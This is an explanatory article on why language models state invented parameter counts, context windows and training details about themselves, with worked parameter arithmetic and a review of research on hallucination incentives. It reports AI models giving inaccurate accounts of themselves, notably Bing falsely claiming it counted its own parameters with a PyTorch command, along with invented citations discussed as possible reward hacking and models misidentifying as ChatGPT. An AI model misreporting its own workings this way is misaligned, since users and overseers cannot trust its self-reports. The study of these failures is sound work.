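# Invented parameter counts, context windows and training details in what language models say about themselves

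## What a model's specifications are and where the true values can be found

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its specifications include its size, how much text it can take in at once, when its training data ends and how its developer trained it. People often ask the model itself for these details. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often reply with a plausible figure, but the developer may have published a different one or none at all.

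A learner taking Andrew Ng's course *Generative AI for Everyone* asked on the forum of DeepLearning.AI, an online teaching company, how anyone finds out a model's parameter count. The course suggests about 1 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) for simple prompts, 10 billion for harder ones and 100 billion for the most complex. To apply this advice, the learner had first asked Claude, Anthropic's model, how large Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are. According to the learner's account in the thread *How many parameters does an LLM model have?*, Claude replied that the companies do not officially disclose the numbers, but still gave an estimate of 100 to 1,000 billion. One forum member answered that counts run from millions to trillions, and another said that users cannot choose them.

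A reader can look up whether the companies disclose their parameter counts, but only people inside the companies can check the range of 100 to 1,000 billion. To assess an answer like this one, a reader needs to know some vocabulary and where developers publish the real numbers.

### Tokens, parameters and training

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction to language models for researchers, gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 different tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, though a provider may allow fewer than the model supports.

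The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. Many recent models have two such counts because they use a design called a mixture of experts, in which part of each layer consists of many parallel blocks, the "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. The total count includes every parameter, while the much smaller active count includes only those that process any single token. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, group parameter count and context length as a model's "footprint", one of four things they advise researchers to weigh before picking a model.

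Training starts with pretraining, by far the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), pretraining used about 8.2 trillion of the roughly 8.5 trillion tokens used to train A.X K2, SK Telecom's successor to A.X K1. The later stages, called post-training, turn this text predictor into an assistant. One well-known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer.

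A model's declared cutoff is the date when its developer says the collection of training text stopped. It can be well before the model's release. Barolo gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025 with a cutoff of 30 September 2024.

After training, a model can still receive information through its input. Developers often place a system prompt before the conversation, a text that the model reads along with the user's words. If the prompt states the model's context limit or name, the model can repeat it.

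A confabulation is a fluent, specific statement that a model makes without information to support it and without intent to deceive. The word comes from the study of memory disorders, where it describes patients who fill gaps with invented detail and believe what they are saying. A liar says something they believe is false in order to mislead, but a model that gives a wrong parameter count does not, as far as anyone can tell, contain the correct one. The reply "this figure is not public" is not a confabulation if it is true, because the public record supports it.

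### Where developers publish the values

The best evidence exists for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The parameters come with a configuration file, usually named config.json, which software reads to build the model before loading the parameters into it. If the file gave the wrong number of layers, the parameters would not fit and the model would not run. The entry for context length is less reliable, because it records a limit the developer declares, and the model's shape does not depend on it in the same way.

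Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows how much a reader can learn from such a file. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* set the file's entries beside the developer's own description. The file lists 93 layers, 92 of them with experts; 896 experts in each of those layers, of which 16 work on any one token; a context window of 1,048,576 tokens; and a vocabulary of 163,840. The entries that SemiAnalysis list do not include a total parameter count, but anyone can work most of it out from them. An expert in this design consists of three grids of numbers, each 3,584 by 3,072, so the experts together contain

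3 × 3,584 × 3,072 × 896 × 92 ≈ 2.72 trillion parameters.

The attention layers, a few shared blocks and the vocabulary table account for the rest of the 2.8 trillion total parameters listed in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. That page is a model card, a short document that developers publish alongside a model, and it also lists 104 billion active parameters. Developers give fuller descriptions in technical reports. Moonshot AI released one with the parameters, as Lv (2026) reported for the news service Yicai in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

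It is best to consult these documents directly, because press reports can get the values wrong. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026), a report in the Hong Kong newspaper *The Standard*, put the active parameters at approximately 50 billion, less than half the 104 billion on the model card. The error probably came from multiplying the total of 2.8 trillion parameters by the fraction of experts used for each token (16 of 896, or 1/56), which gives exactly 50 billion. That calculation leaves out the attention layers and shared blocks, which every token also passes through and which bring the number up to 104 billion. The wrong figure was in print within days of the model's release, even though the model was fully documented and no chatbot had invented the number. A model whose training data includes the article could well reproduce it.

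Even open-weight developers tend to withhold their training data. The Kimi K3 card has no field for it, and Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot AI described how it collected its datasets but did not release them. NVIDIA's card for an earlier model in the family, *moonshotai kimi k2 6*, lists both the size of the text data and the developer's collection method as "Undisclosed". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Barolo points to an exception elsewhere, the OLMo 2 models, for which the research institute Ai2 released the data and training logs as well as the parameters.

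For closed models, which customers can use only through servers run by the developer or its partners, the main source is the documentation for programmers. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a context window of 1 million tokens, a maximum output of 128K tokens and a cutoff of June 2026. Programs can also fetch the token limits of any available model through Anthropic's Models API, so programmers don't need to ask Claude for them. Pages for individual models give more detail on dates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the training data cutoff and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately, though both are June 2026 for that model.

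These pages give no parameter count, layer count or other figure about the network's design. Most of the large closed developers leave the same gap. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard from a research centre at Stanford University, gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information about the model, a heading that includes size and architecture. Anthropic's absence from that list doesn't mean that it published Claude's size, because the heading also covers easier disclosures, such as whether a model accepts images. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that the scores are based on models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4. All of these now have successors, so the scores are becoming dated.

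The same company can release some models openly and keep others closed. In a table of model families, Stoltz and colleagues mark both OpenAI and Google as having some open-weight models, whereas Anthropic's Claude is available only through its API and chat products. The size of one OpenAI model can therefore be public while the size of another is not.

Comparing Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5.2 shows which specifications a reader can check in late 2026. Both models are near the top of their class. On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first among proprietary models and Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training.

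| Field | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.8 trillion | Not public |
| Active parameters | 104 billion | Not public |
| Layers | 93 | Not public |
| Context window | 1,048,576 tokens | 1M tokens |
| Maximum output | Not on the model card | 128K tokens |
| Declared cutoff | Not on the model card | June 2026 |
| Training datasets | Not released | Not on the models page |

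Anthropic states a cutoff even though its model is closed, while the Kimi K3 card does not give one. Some of the entries for K3 do not apply to its successor. The newer model has the same total number of parameters and about the same number of active ones, but Moonshot AI replaced some of the attention layers with a more efficient kind, as 问舟 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology site IT Home in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

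### Marking an answer

An answer about a specification either matches the published value, contradicts it, is too vague to test, or concerns a value that isn't public.

Any fair test has to allow for rounding. If Kimi K3 is asked for its context window, an answer of "one million tokens" matches the true value of 1,048,576, which the developer also rounds to one million, while "128,000 tokens" contradicts it. Similarly, the model card lists the vocabulary as 160K and the configuration file lists it as 163,840, and the two agree if K means 1,024.

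The tester also has to know which model gave the answer. Anthropic lists a context window of 200K tokens for the older Claude Opus 4.1 and 1M for Claude Fable 5.2, so "200,000 tokens" would be the wrong answer from Fable 5.2. The forum post does not name a version of Claude, so if the learner had asked about context length, no one could now tell whether the reply was correct.

A model's answer that its parameter count is not public can also be wrong. The answer matches the record when Claude Fable 5.2 gives it, but from Kimi K3 it would contradict the number in the introduction to its model card.

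Vague answers are hard to score and need a category of their own. "My developers trained me on a large and varied collection of text" is true of practically every language model, so no document could contradict it. Marking it correct would reward the model for an uninformative answer, but marking it wrong would be unfair.

Specifications with no public value need the most care. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 says it has 600 billion parameters. Nobody outside Anthropic can show that this is false, so a test that counts only contradictions would miss it. The answer is still at fault when the model gives it, because the reader has no more reason to believe 600 billion than 300 or 900 billion. If Anthropic later published a count of 600 billion, the answer would have been a lucky guess. For the size of most leading closed models, outsiders can judge only whether a claim is supported, not whether it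 is accurate.

When a model states one of its specifications, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is leaking the true figure or guessing. The developer could have put the figure in the training data or the system prompt, where outsiders can't see it. A number that changes each time the model is asked is probably a guess, but a consistent number is only weak evidence of a real source, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

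Claude's answer to the learner on the forum is a mild case. Claude correctly said at the start that the numbers are not public, and it called its range an estimate. It may have been repeating estimates published by outsiders. But the post includes no source or method for the range, which covers the products of three companies at once and has an upper end ten times its lower end. Every value in it is at or above 100 billion, the level the course gives for the most complex work, so the range could not have helped the learner choose between the three.

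## Where a model's answer about itself comes from

When someone asks a model "How many parameters do you have?", the answer can come from its pretraining text, from example answers that its developer wrote for post-training, or from the system prompt. If none of these contains the number, the model cannot find it by examining itself, but it can still guess, and the guess will resemble the answers people usually give to such questions.

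### Why a network cannot count its own parameters

A language model generates an answer about itself one token at a time. In simplified terms, software splits the question into tokens and replaces each with a list of numbers from a table. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by its parameters, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own parameters. After the last layer, every token in the vocabulary has a score. The software uses the scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

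Throughout this process, the parameters are only numbers to multiply by. Imagine a tiny network that multiplies two inputs by its two parameters, 2 and 3, and adds the products. If both inputs are 1, the output is 5. A second network does the same with five inputs and five parameters, all equal to 1, and its output is also 5. Nobody could tell from the 5 which network produced it. Likewise, the values of a real model's billions of parameters affect its output, but no step counts how many there are.

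An ordinary program can count a model's parameters by multiplying out the dimensions in the configuration file, as in the calculation for Kimi K3. That program runs outside the network, and its result reaches the model only if someone puts it in the model's input. A model that gives its parameter count correctly has therefore learned the number as a fact in training, read it in the input, or guessed it.

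Some researchers have found that models have access to parts of their own internal workings. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of 115 models, lists several of these findings. Binder and colleagues showed that models can learn to predict features of their own behaviour, such as whether they would give a sycophantic reply, more accurately than chance. Anthropic reported that models can describe some of their internal processes without being trained to. The study concludes that self-reports are more than confabulation. But these experiments concern a model's habits and the activity in its network as it runs, both of which affect what it writes. A parameter count stays the same whatever the model is processing, so it provides no changing signal for the model to detect.

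Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen, is closer to a specification. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) prompts a model to write a factual or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to judge from that sentence whether its temperature is high or low. The software applies the temperature after the network has scored the possible tokens, so the model can judge only from the finished sentence, as any other reader would. The sentence may be crazy only because the prompt called for a crazy one.

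### What the model read in pretraining

A developer has to fix the size of a model's network before pretraining begins, so it could include the parameter count in the training text. Otherwise, the count is unlikely to appear there, because most of the text dates from before anyone outside the company had written about the model. The text also contains model cards, news stories and forum threads about earlier models, including outsiders' estimates of the size of closed ones. A model can learn from these that people give parameter counts in billions, and which counts are common.

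A model can sometimes get the right answer from older text. For example, a total parameter count learned from the Kimi K3 model card would also be correct for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the same training text could include the newspaper report that got K3's active parameters wrong, and pretraining doesn't mark either document as more reliable.

Models may also answer questions about themselves from what they have learned about AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this for behaviour. They measured how often 12 model entries from six companies did things such as abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, then asked the models to predict their own rates. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. When they could see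 the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. But their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" matched the rates about as well, with a correlation of 0.28, and the answers that other models gave about themselves had a correlation of 0.35.

The word "you" in the question therefore did not improve the predictions. Blandfort and Pawar did not ask about size or context length, so their results are only indirect evidence about specifications. Still, the models could say little about their own behaviour that was specific to them, even though training shapes behaviour directly. There is even less reason to expect a model to know a number that its training may never have included.

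### Answers that developers write

Post-training usually includes example conversations, and developers can write some of them about the model itself. Few developers publish these examples, but Ai2 has released the set it wrote to teach OLMo 2 how to answer questions about itself. The file consists of 24 different items, repeated many times.

Ten of the items are about OLMo or Ai2: the model's name, who built it, whether it is open source and how Ai2 trained it. Four compare OLMo with ChatGPT, Google, Claude and Llama 2. The rest cover blank messages, greetings, requests for logos made of typed characters, random keystrokes and the model's favourite drink. None of the 24 answers gives OLMo 2's parameter count, context window, number of layers or training cutoff.

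The answer about the drink first states that a language model has no preferences, then that it is "partial to kombucha". If OLMo 2 gives this answer, it is repeating a joke that someone at Ai2 wrote. The joke has the same grammar as a true statement about the model, and training works the same way on both.

In the set, the answer to "How are you trained?" lists two stages, "pretraining on a large set of texts and then finetuning to follow user instructions", and links to a blog post about OLMo 2. Ai2's published recipe for OLMo 2 has three steps after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example conversations. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it gets a reward when a program confirms that its answer is right, for example on a maths problem.

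The written answer is therefore incomplete. A generous marker could take "finetuning" to cover all three later steps and call the answer vague, while a strict one could say it leaves out two of them. Neither should call it a confabulation when OLMo 2 gives it, because the model has a source for the answer and the fault is in that source. The written answer doesn't cover which rewards Ai2 used, so if the user then asks about them, the model has to draw on something else, such as the generic account of RLHF that many models give.

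Ai2 also published a parallel set for Tülu 3, its series of openly documented post-training recipes and models. Many of the answers are the same, but some about training and size differ.

| Topic | OLMo 2 set | Tülu 3 set |
|---|---|---|
| Training stages | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Pretraining, instruction tuning and preference tuning |
| Link for details | Blog post on OLMo 2 | Paper from 2023 |
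| Reinforcement learning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| The model's own parameter count | None | None |
| The model's own context window | None | None |
| Size of OLMo | None | 70 billion parameters |

The Tülu 3 answer about training is more detailed because it separates preference tuning from instruction tuning, but it leaves out reinforcement learning. It also links to *How Far Can Camels Go?*, which predates Tülu 3 and describes an earlier generation of Tülu.

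The figure of 70 billion is in the answer to "Can you tell me about OLMo?", which describes OLMo as a planned model "expected in early 2024". In the OLMo 2 version of the same item, Ai2 removed the figure and wrote that it had already released several OLMo models. A Tülu model that learned the older answer could give 70 billion as OLMo's size long after the plan was out of date. The model could even give that figure as its own size, because another item in the set describes Tülu as part of the OLMo project.

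A developer could easily fix the problem with examples like these. Ai2 could have added a 25th item with the parameter count and repeated it as often as the others. Ai2 may have left the count out because OLMo 2 comes in several sizes, so a shared set would have needed a different answer for each.

### The system prompt and other input

Developers use system prompts to give a model facts about itself, including its cutoff date. If the prompt gives a context window of 200,000 tokens, the model's answer will be as accurate as that figure.

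The system prompt is separate from the model, so the same model can answer differently depending on where it is used. It may give the right figure in the developer's chat product, where the system prompt includes that figure, and a wrong one when a programmer uses it through the API without a system prompt. If a company replaces the model behind its product but forgets to update the prompt, the new model may repeat the old model's figure.

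A model that can search the web may find its own model card, and an open-weight model that can run programs may be able to open its own configuration file. In both cases the answer comes from a document that the user could also check.

A user who can edit the system prompt can test whether a number in the model's answer came from there by changing the number in the prompt. If the answer changes to match, the model was copying from the prompt. Testing whether the answer came from training requires searching the training data, which is possible for OLMo 2 but not for most other models.

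### A guess that looks like an answer

If no source contains the number, the network still produces a score for every possible next token. After the words "I have", a number followed by "billion parameters" fits the question well, because such sentences usually continue that way. Sizes that many earlier models share, such as 7 billion or 70 billion, are likely to get higher scores than unusual ones. The software then picks a token partly at random, so another attempt may give a different number.

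Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show the same thing with a birthday. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. All three answers followed the requested day-and-month format, and none expressed doubt.

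They call such plausible falsehoods "hallucinations". The term overlaps with confabulation, but it does not cover a guess that happens to be right.

### Why the model guesses with confidence

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, blame the way developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average whenever the model has any chance of being right. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their benchmark scores, so they tend to favour versions that guess.

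Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and to tell the model about the penalty in the question. They set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the level of confidence that the tester wants before the model answers. The average score for a guess is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*.

For example, suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right that it has 70 billion parameters, so *p* = 0.3. Under ordinary grading, it earns 0.3 points on average by giving the number and 0 by admitting that it doesn't know. If the tester wants 75% confidence, then *t* = 0.75 and the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The guess now earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so "I don't know" is the better answer. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this case as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

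Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. Figures from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the paper, show the effect for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns of this table give each model's points per 100 questions under the scoring rules, calculated from those figures.

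| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without penalty | Score with penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

Under ordinary grading, o4-mini scores two points higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, it scores 47 points lower.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a later version of the work, tested what happens when the question states the penalty for a wrong answer. It used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. The models declined more often when the stated penalty was higher, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

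Kalai and colleagues also tried to reduce errors by asking the model twice and withholding the answer if the two replies disagreed. Without a stated rule, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers from 0.05 to 0.28 per question. A user can do the same with a question about parameters, though this catches only guesses that vary.

The argument applies to self-descriptions only indirectly. None of the ten benchmarks tests what a model knows about its own design, so the grading can't have rewarded guesses about size in particular. A habit of guessing learned on other questions would have to carry over to questions about the model itself. That is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it.

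### Facts that appear once and facts that never appear

Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of guessing to pretraining, though grading may explain why it survives post-training. They compare writing a true statement with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is true. A model that can't tell someone's real birthday from the 364 wrong dates can't reliably produce the right one either. It can learn spelling patterns from many examples, but it can't infer one person's birthday from other people's.

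From this they derive a lower limit on errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full version of the limit is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in the training text. With *s* = 0.2, *E* = 364 and *N* = 1 billion, the two middle terms total about 0.01, so the limit is about 19% minus *δ*. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small.

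The number of facts that appear only once in a sample of text indicates how many are missing from it. If many birthdays appear only once in a large sample, many others probably don't appear at all. Alan Turing devised this method of estimation. In simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the error rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved the error rate in some cases and increased *δ*, as the theory predicts.

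A model's own parameter count often never appeared in its training data, and the theory applies even more directly to such facts. A model that has never seen a person's birthday and picks a date at random will be wrong 364 times out of 365. A guess of 7 or 70 billion parameters is more likely to be right, because some sizes are much more common than others. A model that knows its developer makes only three sizes has about a one in three chance of guessing correctly. The theory's limit is an average over many questions, so it can't be used to predict the answer to this one.

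Another difference is that secrecy about size follows a pattern, and pretraining text often states that large developers of closed models do not publish parameter counts. A new model can learn this and apply it to itself, even though its pretraining text never mentions it. This may be why Claude began its forum reply by saying that the companies do not disclose the numbers.

The limit also applies only to models that have not gone through post-training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a simple system could avoid all such errors by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could teach a model to handle questions about its specifications in the same way.

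### Replies to the argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that false answers are built into the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and that grading is not the main cause. In their view, a transformer continues patterns of words and has no way to detect that it lacks a fact. Training may teach it to write "I don't know", but they consider this another pattern of words, which the model has no way to detect when to use. They propose an external program that checks each answer against a structured record of facts and blocks any that don't match. They report that it stopped all false answers in their tests.

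The SimpleQA figures count against the strongest form of this claim. If gpt-5-thinking-mini knew about as much as o4-mini and had declined questions at random, its accuracy would have fallen by about half, to around 12%, but it was 22%. The newer model seems to have declined mostly the questions it would have got wrong, which means something in the network distinguished them from the rest. The comparison is rough because the two models may not know the same facts.

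Checking a model's answer against an external record is a good idea for specifications, because some of them have a reliable record, which many other questions lack. An open-weight model has a configuration file, and Anthropic's API returns the token limits of its models. A chat product could look up the number there before showing the user an answer. The size of a closed model has no public record, so the check could only block the model's guess.

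Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether post-training makes models invent things. The study used 900 questions on law, science and medicine and 12 versions of open-weight models, some before and some after post-training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the others, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups.

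This fits the view that training rewards answers that look well supported, but Naboulsi does not consider that view proved. If rewards were the cause, the increase should have been largest on the questions where an invented citation was most tempting, and it was not. The models may instead have been following instructions by supplying sources when asked. "How many parameters do you have?" also calls for a specific answer, so under either explanation, a post-trained model would give a number. The models in the study had between 8 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the largest current models may behave better.

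Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, agrees that benchmarks should reward models for declining to answer, but doubts that this would be enough. Benchmark scores affect which models look best at release, but a new scoring rule changes the rewards used in reinforcement learning only if the developer also trains on the benchmark. Ravikumar cites an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training for reasoning made models 24% worse, on average, at declining questions they should not answer. Ravikumar also acknowledges that training for honesty has already reduced the problem in the models that people use.

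There is also a commercial objection. In *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, an article for the website Futurism, Tangermann reports that Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argues that people would stop using a chatbot that often admitted it was unsure, and that measuring uncertainty would need more computing power. This may be true of medical or historical questions, which users ask because they need an answer, but it is much less convincing for parameter counts. Few people would leave a chatbot because it didn't know its own size, and a developer could use a handful of written examples to teach it to say that it doesn't know.

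### When a model takes itself for another

A model can also give a figure that is correct for a different model. Web pages contain many copied conversations with ChatGPT, and some developers train their models on answers from another company's model. A model that learns from this text may call itself ChatGPT. Researchers tested 27 models for this identity confusion and found it in several.

Once the wrong name is in the answer, it affects the rest, because the network's input includes the words it has already produced. After "I am ChatGPT, made by OpenAI", the likely continuations are facts and rumours about OpenAI's models. The answer might then include a figure of 175 billion parameters, the published size of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The number is real and the model may give it every time, so a web search for the figure or a second attempt might not reveal the mistake. To check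 whether the figure applies, the user has to find out which model is answering.

Ai2 tried to prevent this confusion by including the question "Are you ChatGPT?" in both of its sets, with the answer that the model is a different assistant, made by Ai2. This can correct the name the model gives, but it doesn't teach the model its own parameter count to use in place of GPT-3's.

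## Parameter counts

Anyone with a model's configuration file can calculate its parameter count with a few multiplications. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, is a good first example because it is dense, meaning that it has no experts and each token passes through every layer in full.

### Counting Llama 3.1 8B

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the dimensions of the 8B model: 32 layers, a width of 4,096, a feed-forward width of 14,336, 32 attention heads and 8 key-value heads. The width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. The configuration file has the same values. It also shows that the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens and that the model uses separate tables for reading tokens in and for scoring possible next tokens, both of which are needed to calculate the parameter count.

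Each table has one row of 4,096 numbers for every token in the vocabulary, so together they contain

2 × 128,256 × 4,096 = 1,050,673,152 parameters.

The rest are in the layers. Each layer has an attention part, where a token picks up information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Attention uses four grids of numbers. The query and output grids measure 4,096 by 4,096. The key and value grids are narrower, because the 32 heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Each head works on 4,096 ÷ 32 = 128 numbers, so these two grids measure 4,096 by 1,024 (8 × 128). The attention part of one layer therefore has

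2 × 4,096 × 4,096 + 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 = 41,943,040 parameters.

The feed-forward part has three grids of 4,096 by 14,336:

3 × 4,096 × 14,336 = 176,160,768 parameters.

Two short lists that rescale the numbers add another 8,192, which brings a layer to 218,112,000 and all 32 layers to 6,979,584,000. With the two token tables and one last rescaling list of 4,096, the total is

8,030,261,248 parameters,

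or about 8.03 billion, which Meta rounds to 8B.

Readers can quickly check the parameter count against the size of the download. The configuration file specifies two bytes per parameter, so the download should be about 16.1 gigabytes, and half its size in gigabytes is the count in billions. This doesn't work for compressed versions of a model, which use fewer bytes per parameter.

General formulas can be slightly off. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) gives the formula *L* × (4*d*² + 3*dm*) for the parameter count of Llama-type models without the token tables, where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the width and *m* the feed-forward width. For Llama 3.1 8B, the result is 7.78 billion instead of 6.98 billion, because the formula counts the key and value grids as the same size as the query grid, and in this model they are smaller. Adding the token tables raises the result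 to 8.8 billion.

The choice of what to count also matters more for small models. The token tables make up 13% of Llama 3.1 8B, but only about 1% of the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405.9 billion parameters by the same sum. "About 7 billion" is a defensible count of the smaller model's layers alone, but if Llama 3.1 8B gave that answer in a chat, it would more likely be repeating the size of an older model, such as the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

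### Two right answers for one model

Mixtral 8x22B, a mixture-of-experts model that the French company Mistral released in 2024, has about 141 billion parameters in total but uses only about 39 billion for any one token. Each of its 56 layers has eight experts, two of which process any one token. The model has a width of 6,144, and each expert consists of three 6,144 by 16,384 matrices, or about 302 million parameters. The attention matrices in all the layers add 4.9 billion parameters, and the token tables add 0.4 billion.

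| Experts counted in each layer | Experts | Attention and tables | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight (total) | 135.3 billion | 5.3 billion | 140.6 billion |
| Two (active) | 33.8 billion | 5.3 billion | 39.1 billion |
| One | 16.9 billion | 5.3 billion | 22.2 billion |

Mistral's own figures are 141 billion parameters in total and 39 billion active. The "22B" in the name is roughly the size the model would have with a single expert per layer, as the last row shows. The total is less than 8 times 22 billion, or 176 billion, because that calculation counts the attention grids and the token tables eight times.

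The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, because any expert may be needed for the next token. The active count determines how much arithmetic each token takes. Mixtral 8x22B has 141 billion total parameters and 39 billion active ones, so either figure is a correct answer about its size if the answer makes clear which count it gives. A tester who has only one of the two figures would mark the other as wrong. The two counts can differ greatly, as in Kimi K3, whose total of 2.8 trillion is 27 times its active count.

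Even a model's total parameter count can have two values. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gives 671 billion parameters for its V3 model, but the download contains 685 billion because it includes a 14-billion-parameter module that predicts more than one token ahead. A fair test should accept either number.

### What models answer when asked

No published study appears to have asked a large set of models for their parameter counts and compared the replies with documented figures. The only evidence comes from individual conversations, which show that a model can give a certain answer but not how often it does. One example is Claude's reply to the learner on the course forum.

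When Microsoft's chatbot was still called Bing, it told a user that its neural network contained billions of parameters. The user asked how it knew, and it replied that it could count them and had looked up the dimensions of its own grids with a command from PyTorch, a programming toolkit. Asked again, it said it had both learned the number in training and checked it with the command.

"Billions" was almost certainly true but too vague to be useful. The explanation was a confabulation, since even a chatbot that can run programs normally runs them on a separate computer that doesn't hold the model. The follow-up question produced a more detailed falsehood than the original question did, and some models invent a whole design when a user keeps asking.

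Nobody seems to have counted how often models claim GPT-3's 175 billion parameters as their own, or how often newer ones decline to answer. Questions about other subjects provide indirect evidence on declining. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) put 1,400 factual questions to 188 models and recorded whether each reply was correct, wrong or an admission of ignorance. On the most obscure questions, when GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini did not give the right answer, they gave a wrong one 98% to 99% of the time. The figure was 89% to 97% for Google's smaller Gemma models, averaged 11% for Claude models, and was 3% to 4% for the smallest GPT-5 models.

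If the same tendencies hold when models are asked about their parameter counts, GPT-4.1 would usually invent a number and the small GPT-5 models would usually decline, unless OpenAI trained them separately on questions about themselves.

Li's results also suggest that models are especially likely to get questions with numerical answers wrong. Models gave wrong answers to 37% to 47% of questions about the year in which something was founded, but to less than 1% of questions about capital cities. Capitals are better known, which accounts for some of the gap. Li also points out that any plausible four-digit number can serve as a year. Similarly, any plausible number can serve as a parameter count.

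### Errors in the written record

Researchers also get parameter counts wrong, and models learn from what researchers write. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests when models' knowledge of the news ends. One of its tables covers 35 models and gives parameter counts for 21 of them. The table cites sources for most of the dates that come from developers, but for none of the parameter counts. At least four of the counts are wrong or unsupported.

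For comparison, *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) gives parameter counts of 104 billion for Command R+ and 109 billion for Llama 4 Scout.

| Model | Listed size | Total | Active | What the listed figure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 35B | 104B | 104B (dense) | The size of Command R, a smaller model |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 22B | 141B | 39B | The size with one expert per layer |
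| Llama 4 Scout | 17B | 109B | 17B | The active count |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 175B | Not public | Not public | The size of GPT-3 |

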